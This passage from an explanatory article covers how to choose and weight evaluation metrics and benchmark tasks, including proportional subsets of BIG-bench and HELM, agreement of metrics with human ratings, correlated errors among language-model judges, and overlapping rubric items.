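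The logarithm arises because each step reduces the number of uncovered colours by at least a fixed fraction. Each colour belongs to g of the n metrics, so the best remaining metric always covers at least g / n of the colours still uncovered.

Some sets of rankings need nearly as many metrics as the bound allows. The proof extends the four-metric example by adding, for every possible group of g metrics, a system that only those metrics rank highly, so the subset can leave out at most g − 1 metrics. For 100 metrics and g = 10, the evaluator would have to keep 91. But the construction would need about 35 trillion systems, so we can infer little from it about a table of a few dozen.

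For proportionality, (1 / ε²) × ln(2m) metrics are always enough, and some rankings require a number of the same order. Halving ε quadruples the number given by this formula. The number doesn't depend on the size of the full set, much as an opinion poll's precision depends mainly on how many people answer, not on the size of the country.

For 20 systems and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 369 metrics. That would be a large reduction from a pool of 5,000, but it is no help with a pool of 100. The proof shows that a random subset of this size satisfies the definition at least half the time, so an evaluator with a very large pool could draw random subsets and check each one.

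### What happens to average ranks

If a subset satisfies proportionality with error ε, each system's average score on the subset is also within ε of its average score on the full set. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for every rule that awards points by position, with 1 point for first place, 0 for last and never more points for a lower position than for a higher one.

The Borda count, which orders systems the same way average rank does, shows why. With five systems, it awards 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 points. A system in second place gets 0.75 because it makes three of the four cutoffs (top two, top three and top four). A system's average Borda score is therefore the average, over the four cutoffs, of the share of metrics that place it within the cutoff. No share changes by more than ε, so neither does their average. Other positional rules weight the cutoffs differently, but the weights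 still add up to 1, so the same bound holds.

A small error on this scale can still mean a difference of many places, because average rank can shift by up to ε × (m − 1). That is just under one place with 20 systems and ε = 0.05, but almost 12 places with 120 systems and ε = 0.1.

Two closely matched systems can also swap places. Suppose 52 of 100 metrics rank A above B and 48 rank B above A. In a subset of 25 metrics, 12 favour A and 13 favour B. A's share falls from 52% to 48% and B's rises from 48% to 52%, so the subset satisfies proportionality with ε = 0.04 even though B now leads. The order is certain to stay the same only if one system leads by more than 2ε in the full set.

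This makes it nearly impossible to guarantee that a subset preserves the complete ranking of many systems. With 67 systems, neighbours in the ranking are at most 1 / 66 = 0.015 apart on average, so protecting even an average gap would require an ε below 0.008. But in a pool of 34 metrics, a single metric accounts for 0.029 of the total.

Other selection methods measure agreement with the full ranking without such a guarantee. *SimBA* (2025) uses Pearson correlation to compare models' mean win rates on the subset with those on the full benchmark. The correlation can be high even when there is a large change for one model, which a small ε would rule out. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 350 coding tasks, also has an 80-task version. The selection rule for this version penalises any subset that reverses two systems or leaves them less than 0.025 apart. This targets close pairs, which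 a general error limit does not protect, but only among the systems used to choose the tasks.

### Three collections and the subsets in use

Procaccia and colleagues compared their methods with three subsets that organisations already use. The last column gives the smallest group size that any subset as large as the existing one could guarantee, calculated here from the minimum of n / g.

| Collection | Metrics in full set | Systems ranked | Metrics in existing subset | Smallest possible g at that size |
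|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 tasks | 120 | 24 | 6 |
| HELM | 34 scenarios | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| California hospitals | 50 measures | 282 | 12 | 4 |

In all three cases, the greedy algorithm found a subset that was smaller than the existing one and guaranteed representation for a smaller g. The algorithm also needed far fewer metrics than the theoretical bound, though integer programming found even smaller subsets when g was small. For proportionality, integer programming found subsets that were smaller than the existing ones and had a lower ε. The general formula would have been little use here because it gives a subset smaller than the full set only if ε is above about 0.20 for BIG-bench, 0.38 for HELM and 0.36 for the hospitals.

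These comparisons favour the new methods because they score the subsets on the properties the methods were designed to achieve. The existing subsets also had other purposes. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had stated that HELM's lite version was meant to represent the full set. Cal Hospital Compare, which rates the hospitals, chose its 12 measures in an 18-month process involving many stakeholders. Evaluators can keep such a carefully chosen subset and use the integer program to find which metrics to add. For the hospitals, adding fewer than five measures reduced ε considerably.

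A proportional subset of the hospital measures can still change which hospitals make the safety honour roll. A hospital qualifies if two thirds of its measures are above the 50th percentile and none is below the 10th. Suppose these percentiles are calculated across the 282 hospitals in the study. With ε = 0.1, a hospital in the top half on 70% of the full set could be in the top half on only 60% of the subset, and so miss the honour roll. Another hospital might be below the 10th percentile on one of the 50 measures. Because that measure is only 2% of the full set, the subset could omit it, and the hospital could then qualify.

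### Systems that arrive later

Both definitions apply only to the systems in the table. A new system may do well on the metrics left out, and Procaccia and colleagues have no guarantee for that case. They expect a subset to remain reasonable in the short term and recommend choosing again from time to time. Missing results are also a problem. They kept only the BIG-bench tasks that had scores for all 120 systems. They mention treating missing results as ties for last place, but this would penalise a new system just because its testing was incomplete.

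One way to test a subset is to choose it using some systems and evaluate it on others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) did this 40 times, using half of its 25 systems to choose tasks and the other half to test the choice. The final subset has 40 tasks and needs 17% of the runs of a full evaluation. Its ranking of the 25 systems correlates with the full ranking at ρ = 0.99. But with so few systems, careful selection made the ranking only slightly more accurate, although it reduced the error in the scores.

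Random subsets are also hard to beat in other fields. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose datasets by their own features, without using any model's results, and tried to preserve the models' order by average rank. One of their methods, farthest-first, repeatedly adds the dataset least similar to those already chosen. The table gives the mean ρ between the subset ranking and the full ranking, over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets.

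| Field | Datasets | Models | Farthest-first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Text tasks | 57 | 31 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For time series, five well-chosen datasets were enough for a ρ of 0.95. But a subset with a high ρ can still get first place wrong. On the text tasks, farthest-first scored 0.44 on mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the top of the ranking, while random choice scored 0.64.

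New systems are hardest to evaluate when they outperform all earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods that estimate a model's overall score from a small part of a benchmark. Across 19 benchmarks, the estimates were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit the methods. Few methods then did better than a simple average of the model's results on a random sample. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few scores from the new model improved their predictions more than data from additional older models did. An evaluator with a surprisingly strong new system should therefore run some of the omitted metrics on it before relying on the subset.

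### Whether repeated metrics should keep their weight

A representative subset reproduces any bias in the full set. If a developer adds twenty variants of a favourite metric to the pool, positional representation gives them more places in the subset, and proportionality preserves their share of the total. Procaccia and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure the full set reflects what matters.

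They also allow evaluators to define groups of metrics, such as those in one language, of similar difficulty or supported by a particular expert. The subset must then include at least one metric from a group for every g metrics the group contains. This keeps large groups from being left out, but larger groups still get more places. Equal quotas would correct this imbalance, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* uses them, with five tasks for each of its eight dimensions.

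Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, take the opposite approach by making similar tasks share weight. They point out that a benchmark need not treat its tasks equally, as an election must treat its voters.

In their method, the evaluator first places the tasks in a space where less similar tasks are farther apart. Each point within a distance r of at least one task is divided equally among all the tasks within that distance. A task's weight is its share of the total. Suppose r = 1 and three tasks lie on a line, with P at 0, Q at 10 and a near-copy of Q at 10.2. P gets the whole of a stretch of length 2. Q and its near-copy share a stretch of length 2.2, so each gets 1.1. The weights are 2 / 4.2 = 48% for P and 26% for each of the others, instead of a third each. These weights depend on r and the distance measure, both of which the evaluator has to choose.

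The choice between the two approaches depends on why the pool contains repetition. If designers asked players what mattered to them and created a metric for each answer, several metrics about difficulty may mean that many players care about it, and a subset should preserve that emphasis. If the pool contains several tile counts because they are easy to program, their number does not reflect their importance. The evaluator can then merge the duplicates or make them share weight before choosing a subset that represents the corrected pool. The random selection behind the size bound for proportionality still works with unequal weights if each metric's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight and the same metric can be drawn more than once.

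## Using human judgements to choose and weight metrics

A small, varied set of metrics can still measure nothing that people care about. For example, the length of a level's file name would add variety to any set but doesn't matter to players. Comparing candidate metrics with human ratings is one way to exclude such metrics.

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories with human ratings. Each of its 96 prompts has one story by a person and one by each of ten generators. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Chhun and colleagues then compared 72 automatic metrics with these ratings.

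Two of the metrics, SUPERT and BLANC, were almost unrelated to all the others, so choosing metrics to avoid redundancy would favour both. But only SUPERT was among the three metrics that agreed best with human ratings for any of the rated qualities.

### Item-level and system-level correlation

Item-level correlation measures how well a metric agrees with people about individual artefacts. For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues correlated the metric scores of the ten generated stories for each prompt with their average ratings, then averaged the correlations over the 96 prompts. System-level correlation measures agreement about whole generators. They averaged each generator's scores and ratings over its 96 stories, then correlated the ten pairs of averages. They left out the human stories, whose much higher ratings could have dominated the result.

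A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a story's rating is the sum of its generator's quality, with a variance of 1, and the story's individual merit, with a variance of 3. Metric A measures the generator's quality plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3. Metric B measures the story's individual merit exactly, but adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each generator, with a variance of 1, that is unrelated to quality. This could happen if some generators write longer stories and the metric rewards length.

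| | Item-level correlation | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 1 / (1 + 3/96) = 0.97 |
| Metric B | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | (3/96) / (1 + 3/96) = 0.03 |

Averaging over 96 stories removes most of metric A's noise, but it also removes most of the individual merit that metric B measures and leaves the irrelevant bonus. Metric B would therefore help an editor pick good stories, but it would not help them pick a good generator.

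In HANNA, chrF had the best overall item-level agreement. It compares a story's sequences of characters with those of the human story. At system level, BARTScore, which uses a language model, came first, and chrF was not in the top five. Only BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them, was in the top five at both levels.

The system-level results come from only ten generators. A correlation of 0.9 from ten points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98, and Chhun and colleagues found no significant differences between the three best metrics for any quality. A high system-level correlation also doesn't guarantee that a metric can identify which of two generators people significantly prefer. DepthScore and BaryScore correlated very well with the ratings but did poorly at this.

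Noise in the ratings limits item-level correlations. The average of three ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, where 1 would mean no random disagreement between raters. If ratings have a reliability of r, even a metric that measures the quality perfectly can be expected to correlate with them at only √r. That limit is 0.53 for surprise and 0.75 for complexity, and the best metrics reached 0.33 and 0.59. With nine raters per story instead of three, the limit for surprise would rise to about 0.73.

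### Level metrics and players

Studies of game levels differ on how well metrics match players' experience. Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, had people play levels from several generators. They found that common metrics such as linearity and leniency only weakly reflected players' opinions, and advised against using them in place of user studies. Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Mario*, found strong correlations between level metrics and player experience.

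Both results can be right, because a correlation depends on the metrics, levels and players in the study. A strong correlation is also more likely to arise by chance when a study tests many metrics or compares few generators. With four generators, a metric unrelated to enjoyment would rank them in exactly the players' order one time in 24. A designer should therefore check a strong correlation on new levels before relying on it, preferably levels from the generator that the metric will evaluate.

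### Automatic metrics that agree with one another

Several metrics can agree with one another and all be wrong. *QRelScore* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a system that writes questions about a text. The human-written reference question is about when the newspaper *Common Sense* was first published. The table compares two generated questions.

| Generated question | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
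|---|---|---|---|
| "in what year did Common Sense begin publication?" | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| "who was Common Sense published for the first time?" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The second question makes no sense, but all three metrics score it higher because it shares more words with the reference. An evaluator who treated their agreement as confirmation would be more confident in the wrong ranking.

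Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, looked for this pattern in nine datasets covering dialogue, summaries, translations and image descriptions. For each input, they ranked the systems' outputs by two metrics and calculated the share of output pairs that the metrics ranked in opposite orders. They also treated each kind of human rating, such as readability, as a metric.

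| What they compared | Pairs in opposite orders | Equivalent Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human ratings | 16% | 0.68 |
| Two automatic metrics | 20% | 0.60 |
| A human rating and an automatic metric | 35% | 0.30 |

Colombo and colleagues fitted a model that predicted human ratings from all the automatic metrics combined, but its predictions for new texts rarely had a correlation above 0.4 with the actual ratings. Other human ratings of the same texts were much better predictors. The combined prediction had also improved little over the years as researchers introduced new metrics.

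The first two rows of the table probably overstate agreement. The pool included five variants of ROUGE, and these near-duplicates make automatic metrics look more alike. People who like a text may rate everything about it highly, which would make human ratings look more alike too. Neither effect explains why people and automatic metrics disagree on 35% of the pairs.

### Language-model judges that share mistakes

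Colombo and colleagues' comparison did not include language models prompted to act as judges. These judges handle paraphrases better than word-matching metrics do, but they may make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main test, the judges decided for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli recorded a 1 for each mistake a judge made and a 0 for each correct answer, then correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The mean correlation φ was 0.391. For k judges, the effective number of independent votes is

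k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula comes from setting the variance of the average of k correlated votes equal to that of n independent votes. If each vote has a variance of σ² and any two of the k votes correlate at φ, the first variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k and the second is σ² / n. The formula uses φ rather than the squared correlation used in effective dimensionality because it measures how much averaging reduces error, not the number of directions of variation.

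Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, and with a mean correlation of 0.391 between judges, no number of them would exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Judges from different developers weren't reliably more independent, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46.

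Some of this correlation arises because certain items are hard for every judge. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them. He then simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates at each level but otherwise voted independently. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real judges. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find difficult, so the 22-percentage-point gap may still partly reflect shared difficulty. With ten levels, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the gap, depending on the dataset.

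Colombo and colleagues' warning therefore seems to apply to language-model judges as well. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of items, while the nine models had 2.2 to 2.5. Stronger models have since appeared and may make different mistakes. The tasks also had only two or three possible answers, so the figures may not apply to rating stories.

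Kohli also tried to improve on a simple majority vote. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Another weights each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the sentence task (MNLI), a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench).

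| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighting by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting by accuracy changes little because the judges have similar accuracies, from 64% to 72% on MNLI. Weights proportional to accuracy give the best judge 11.8% of the vote instead of an equal share of 11.1%. Weights also can't correct the 51 items out of 1,000 that all nine judges got wrong. Another method gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, but its results were unstable. It closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench and did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

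Kohli concludes that the problem is correlation between judges rather than how their votes are combined. The table doesn't fully support this, because using only the best judge is also a way of weighting the panel. On SNLI, the best judge alone scores 6.5 points higher than the majority vote, which closes almost half of the gap to independent voting. The evaluator needs items with known answers to find that judge, but can then drop the other eight.

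### Forward selection with ratings as the target

With human ratings, an evaluator can select metrics by how much they help to predict people's opinions. Greedy forward selection then adds whichever metric most increases R², here the share of the variation in the ratings that the chosen metrics explain together. If two metrics correlate with the ratings at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₁₂, then

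R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

QRelScore evaluates generated questions by comparing them with the source text instead of a reference question. On one dataset, it correlated at 0.511 with ratings of whether a question was answerable, which gives an R² of 0.261. The table shows what a second metric would add, using real correlations with ratings but invented correlations with QRelScore.

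| Second metric | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with QRelScore | R² of both | Added R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.473 | 0.9 | 0.262 | 0.001 |
| BLEU | 0.198 | 0.1 | 0.283 | 0.022 |

On its own, BLEU is a much worse metric than BARTScore, but in this example it is the better addition. With enough ratings, a column of random numbers would add almost nothing, so this method largely avoids selecting noise just because it is unlike the other metrics.

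Wang and colleagues, who designed QRelScore, used forward selection to check whether the metric was redundant with older ones. Five people had rated 200 questions from each of four generators. The researchers ran the selection ten times with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, and recorded which metric was chosen most often at each step. QRelScore and its two components tended to come first, closely followed by the reference-based metrics BERTScore, BLEU and BLEURT. They conclude that metrics with and without references complement each other.

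QRelScore is the harmonic mean of its two components, so the early selection of all three is weaker evidence than the early selection of three independent metrics would be. The order of selection is also a poor guide to importance when metrics are correlated, because a tiny difference can decide which of two similar metrics enters first, and the other then adds little. Wang and colleagues cite a 1995 editorial by Bruce Thompson for the method, although its title, *Stepwise regression and stepwise discriminant analysis need not apply here*, suggests that he opposes it. Repeating the selection, as they did, at least shows whether the order is stable.

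### Retrieving and weighting metrics with AutoMetrics

Forward selection needs a pool of candidate metrics, which may not exist for a new task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that creates one. A language model writes 17 new metrics for the task, and in most of them a judge rates a single quality or applies a scoring guide. The system adds 48 published metrics, searches their descriptions for those that suit the task, and keeps 30. It then calculates these for the rated items, standardises the scores and weights them by partial least squares (PLS).

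PLS looks for the weighted sum of metrics that varies most closely with the ratings. Let c₁, …, c_d be the covariances of the d metrics with the ratings. The weights w₁, …, w_d, whose squares must add up to 1, are chosen to maximise

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_d c_d)²

This is largest when the weights are proportional to the covariances, so wⱼ = cⱼ / √(c₁² + … + c_d²). Because the metrics are standardised, each weight is proportional to the metric's own correlation with the ratings. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest absolute weights and fits PLS again to them. Finally, it removes any newly written metric with a negative weight, since each was designed to give better outputs higher scores.

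Ryan and colleagues chose PLS because it copes with correlated metrics and few ratings. Suppose that metrics A and B correlate at 0.95 and C is unrelated to both. Their true correlations with the ratings are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, but a small sample gives 0.52, 0.48 and 0.40. Ordinary regression and PLS then give these weights:

| Correlations with ratings (A, B, C) | Ordinary regression | PLS |
|---|---|---|
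| 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.49 |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.66, −0.14, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.59, 0.49 |

The small change in the data makes B's weight negative in ordinary regression but hardly affects PLS. PLS is stable because it ignores the correlations between metrics, so it doesn't remove redundancy. Limited to two metrics, it would keep A and B, which together explain 26% of the variation in the ratings, even though A and C would explain 41%.

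Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings or choices on test data. The judge is the same language model, prompted with the instructions the human raters received.

| Task | Rated items | Best published metric | GPT-4o-mini judge | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3 judge | AutoMetrics with Qwen3 |
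|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot answers | 20,324 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 5,204 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics beat the single judge in nine of the ten comparisons, most clearly on product descriptions. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where AutoMetrics' scores were unrelated to the ratings. Even the best results are below 0.4, close to the ceiling that Colombo and colleagues found for older metrics. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so stronger judges may do better.

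### Overfitting with few ratings

When there are many metrics to choose from and few ratings, a metric can easily correlate with the ratings by chance. Suppose that 30 independent metrics have nothing to do with people's opinions. The strongest correlation between any of them and the ratings would still typically be about 0.37 with 37 ratings, 0.25 with 80 and 0.09 with 640. A larger pool of metrics therefore helps only if there are enough ratings to identify the useless ones.

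AutoMetrics shows this effect with its two smallest training sets, which had 37 travel plans and 57 product descriptions. On the data used for design decisions, leaving out the published metrics raised τ from 0.33 to 0.43 for travel plans and from 0.47 to 0.50 for product descriptions. For chatbot answers, which had far more ratings, leaving them out lowered τ from 0.39 to 0.31. Ryan and colleagues suspect that published metrics are noisy on unfamiliar tasks and correlate with small sets of ratings by chance. In tests on three larger datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 80 ratings, so AutoMetrics uses only newly written metrics when it has fewer ratings than that.

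Eighty ratings of very similar items are less useful than 80 ratings of varied ones. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues used 200 runs of an airline assistant, but these covered only 25 different tasks. Two of the five selected metrics had negative weights and were dropped, which suggests that the selection had picked up peculiarities of those tasks. When the researchers used the other three to improve the assistant, its success rate on 25 new tasks still rose from 60% to 72%.

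An evaluator who cross-validates the result has to repeat the entire selection in each fold. If the evaluator first uses all the ratings to pick five metrics from 30 and then cross-validates only the weights, the test items have already influenced the choice of metrics.

Metrics can also be checked without new ratings, by testing whether they give lower scores to outputs that have been deliberately made worse. Ryan and colleagues had a language model worsen outputs, and the selected metrics scored the worse version lower in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. This check can expose a metric that matched the ratings by accident, but it covers only the kinds of damage the language model produced.

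### Overlapping items in a rubric

A rubric divides a judgement into a list of items, such as "gives the correct date". A language model checks each item, and the score is a weighted sum of the results. Overlapping items also cause double counting here. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer opening hours, while another mainly makes a recommendation. The second answer gets a higher score because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

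Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, argue for removing redundant items and reducing the weight of correlated ones. They consider a judge that uses a rubric to pick the better of two answers, and prove that

probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

w contains the items' weights, μ is how strongly each item points towards the better answer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the items' errors. If m items are equally useful and equally noisy, and their errors correlate at ρ, the exponent is proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). This is the effective number that Kohli calculated for judges. Twenty items whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 1.9 independent ones.

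The best weights depend on μ, which is unknown without human preferences. Shen and colleagues instead use weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones, and estimate Σ from the items' scores on unlabelled answers. For two items that correlate at ρ with each other and with nothing else, this gives each a weight of 1 / √(1 + ρ), compared with 1 for an independent item of equal variance.

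This only partly corrects the double counting. Suppose a rubric has two items that correlate at 0.8 and a third that is independent. With equal weights, the correlated pair gets 67% of the total weight. The formula reduces this to 60%. Even if the two items were almost identical, they would still get 59%, whereas merging them into one would reduce their share to 50%.

The full method also splits broad items into more specific ones and removes items that favour a weaker model's answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the better answer on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and on PPE, which contains human preferences.

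| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Full method, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Full method, weights from Σ | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from writing and filtering the rubric items. On JudgeBench, these steps account for 14.4 of the 17.7 points gained over using no rubric, and weighting adds the other 3.3. The test used 350 pairs of answers, so 3.3 points is about 12 pairs. The 2.5-point gain on PPE is more reliable because it comes from about 10,200 human preferences.

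The weights may also counteract redundancy. When Shen and colleagues let the method run longer, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with the weights from Σ. They think the later items were more correlated. These experiments did not separately test removing redundant items.

One argument against removing similar items is that repetition can be a sign of importance. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rubric items in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They remove only items with identical wording. They argue that if several roles independently produce similar items, merging them could give an important quality too little weight. Merging would also require another judgement by a language model, which could introduce its own bias.

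On JudgeBench, a small Qwen model scored 55.1% with the five roles, compared with 45.1% when it wrote five rubrics without roles. This shows that the roles produce better items, but not that similar items should each keep their full weight. The same language model plays all five roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence of importance than similar requests from five people would be.

Yang, Pan and colleagues measure importance directly by asking a language model which of two items matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and they calculate weights from the answers. They report that their method consistently outperformed equal weights and competing methods, including the weights from Σ, on six sets of preferences.

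Comparing items in pairs may not remove double counting. If a rubric has three overlapping items and one distinct item, and the model rates all four as equally important, each gets a weight of 25%. The overlapping items then account for 75% of the score, so merging them before comparing importance is safer.
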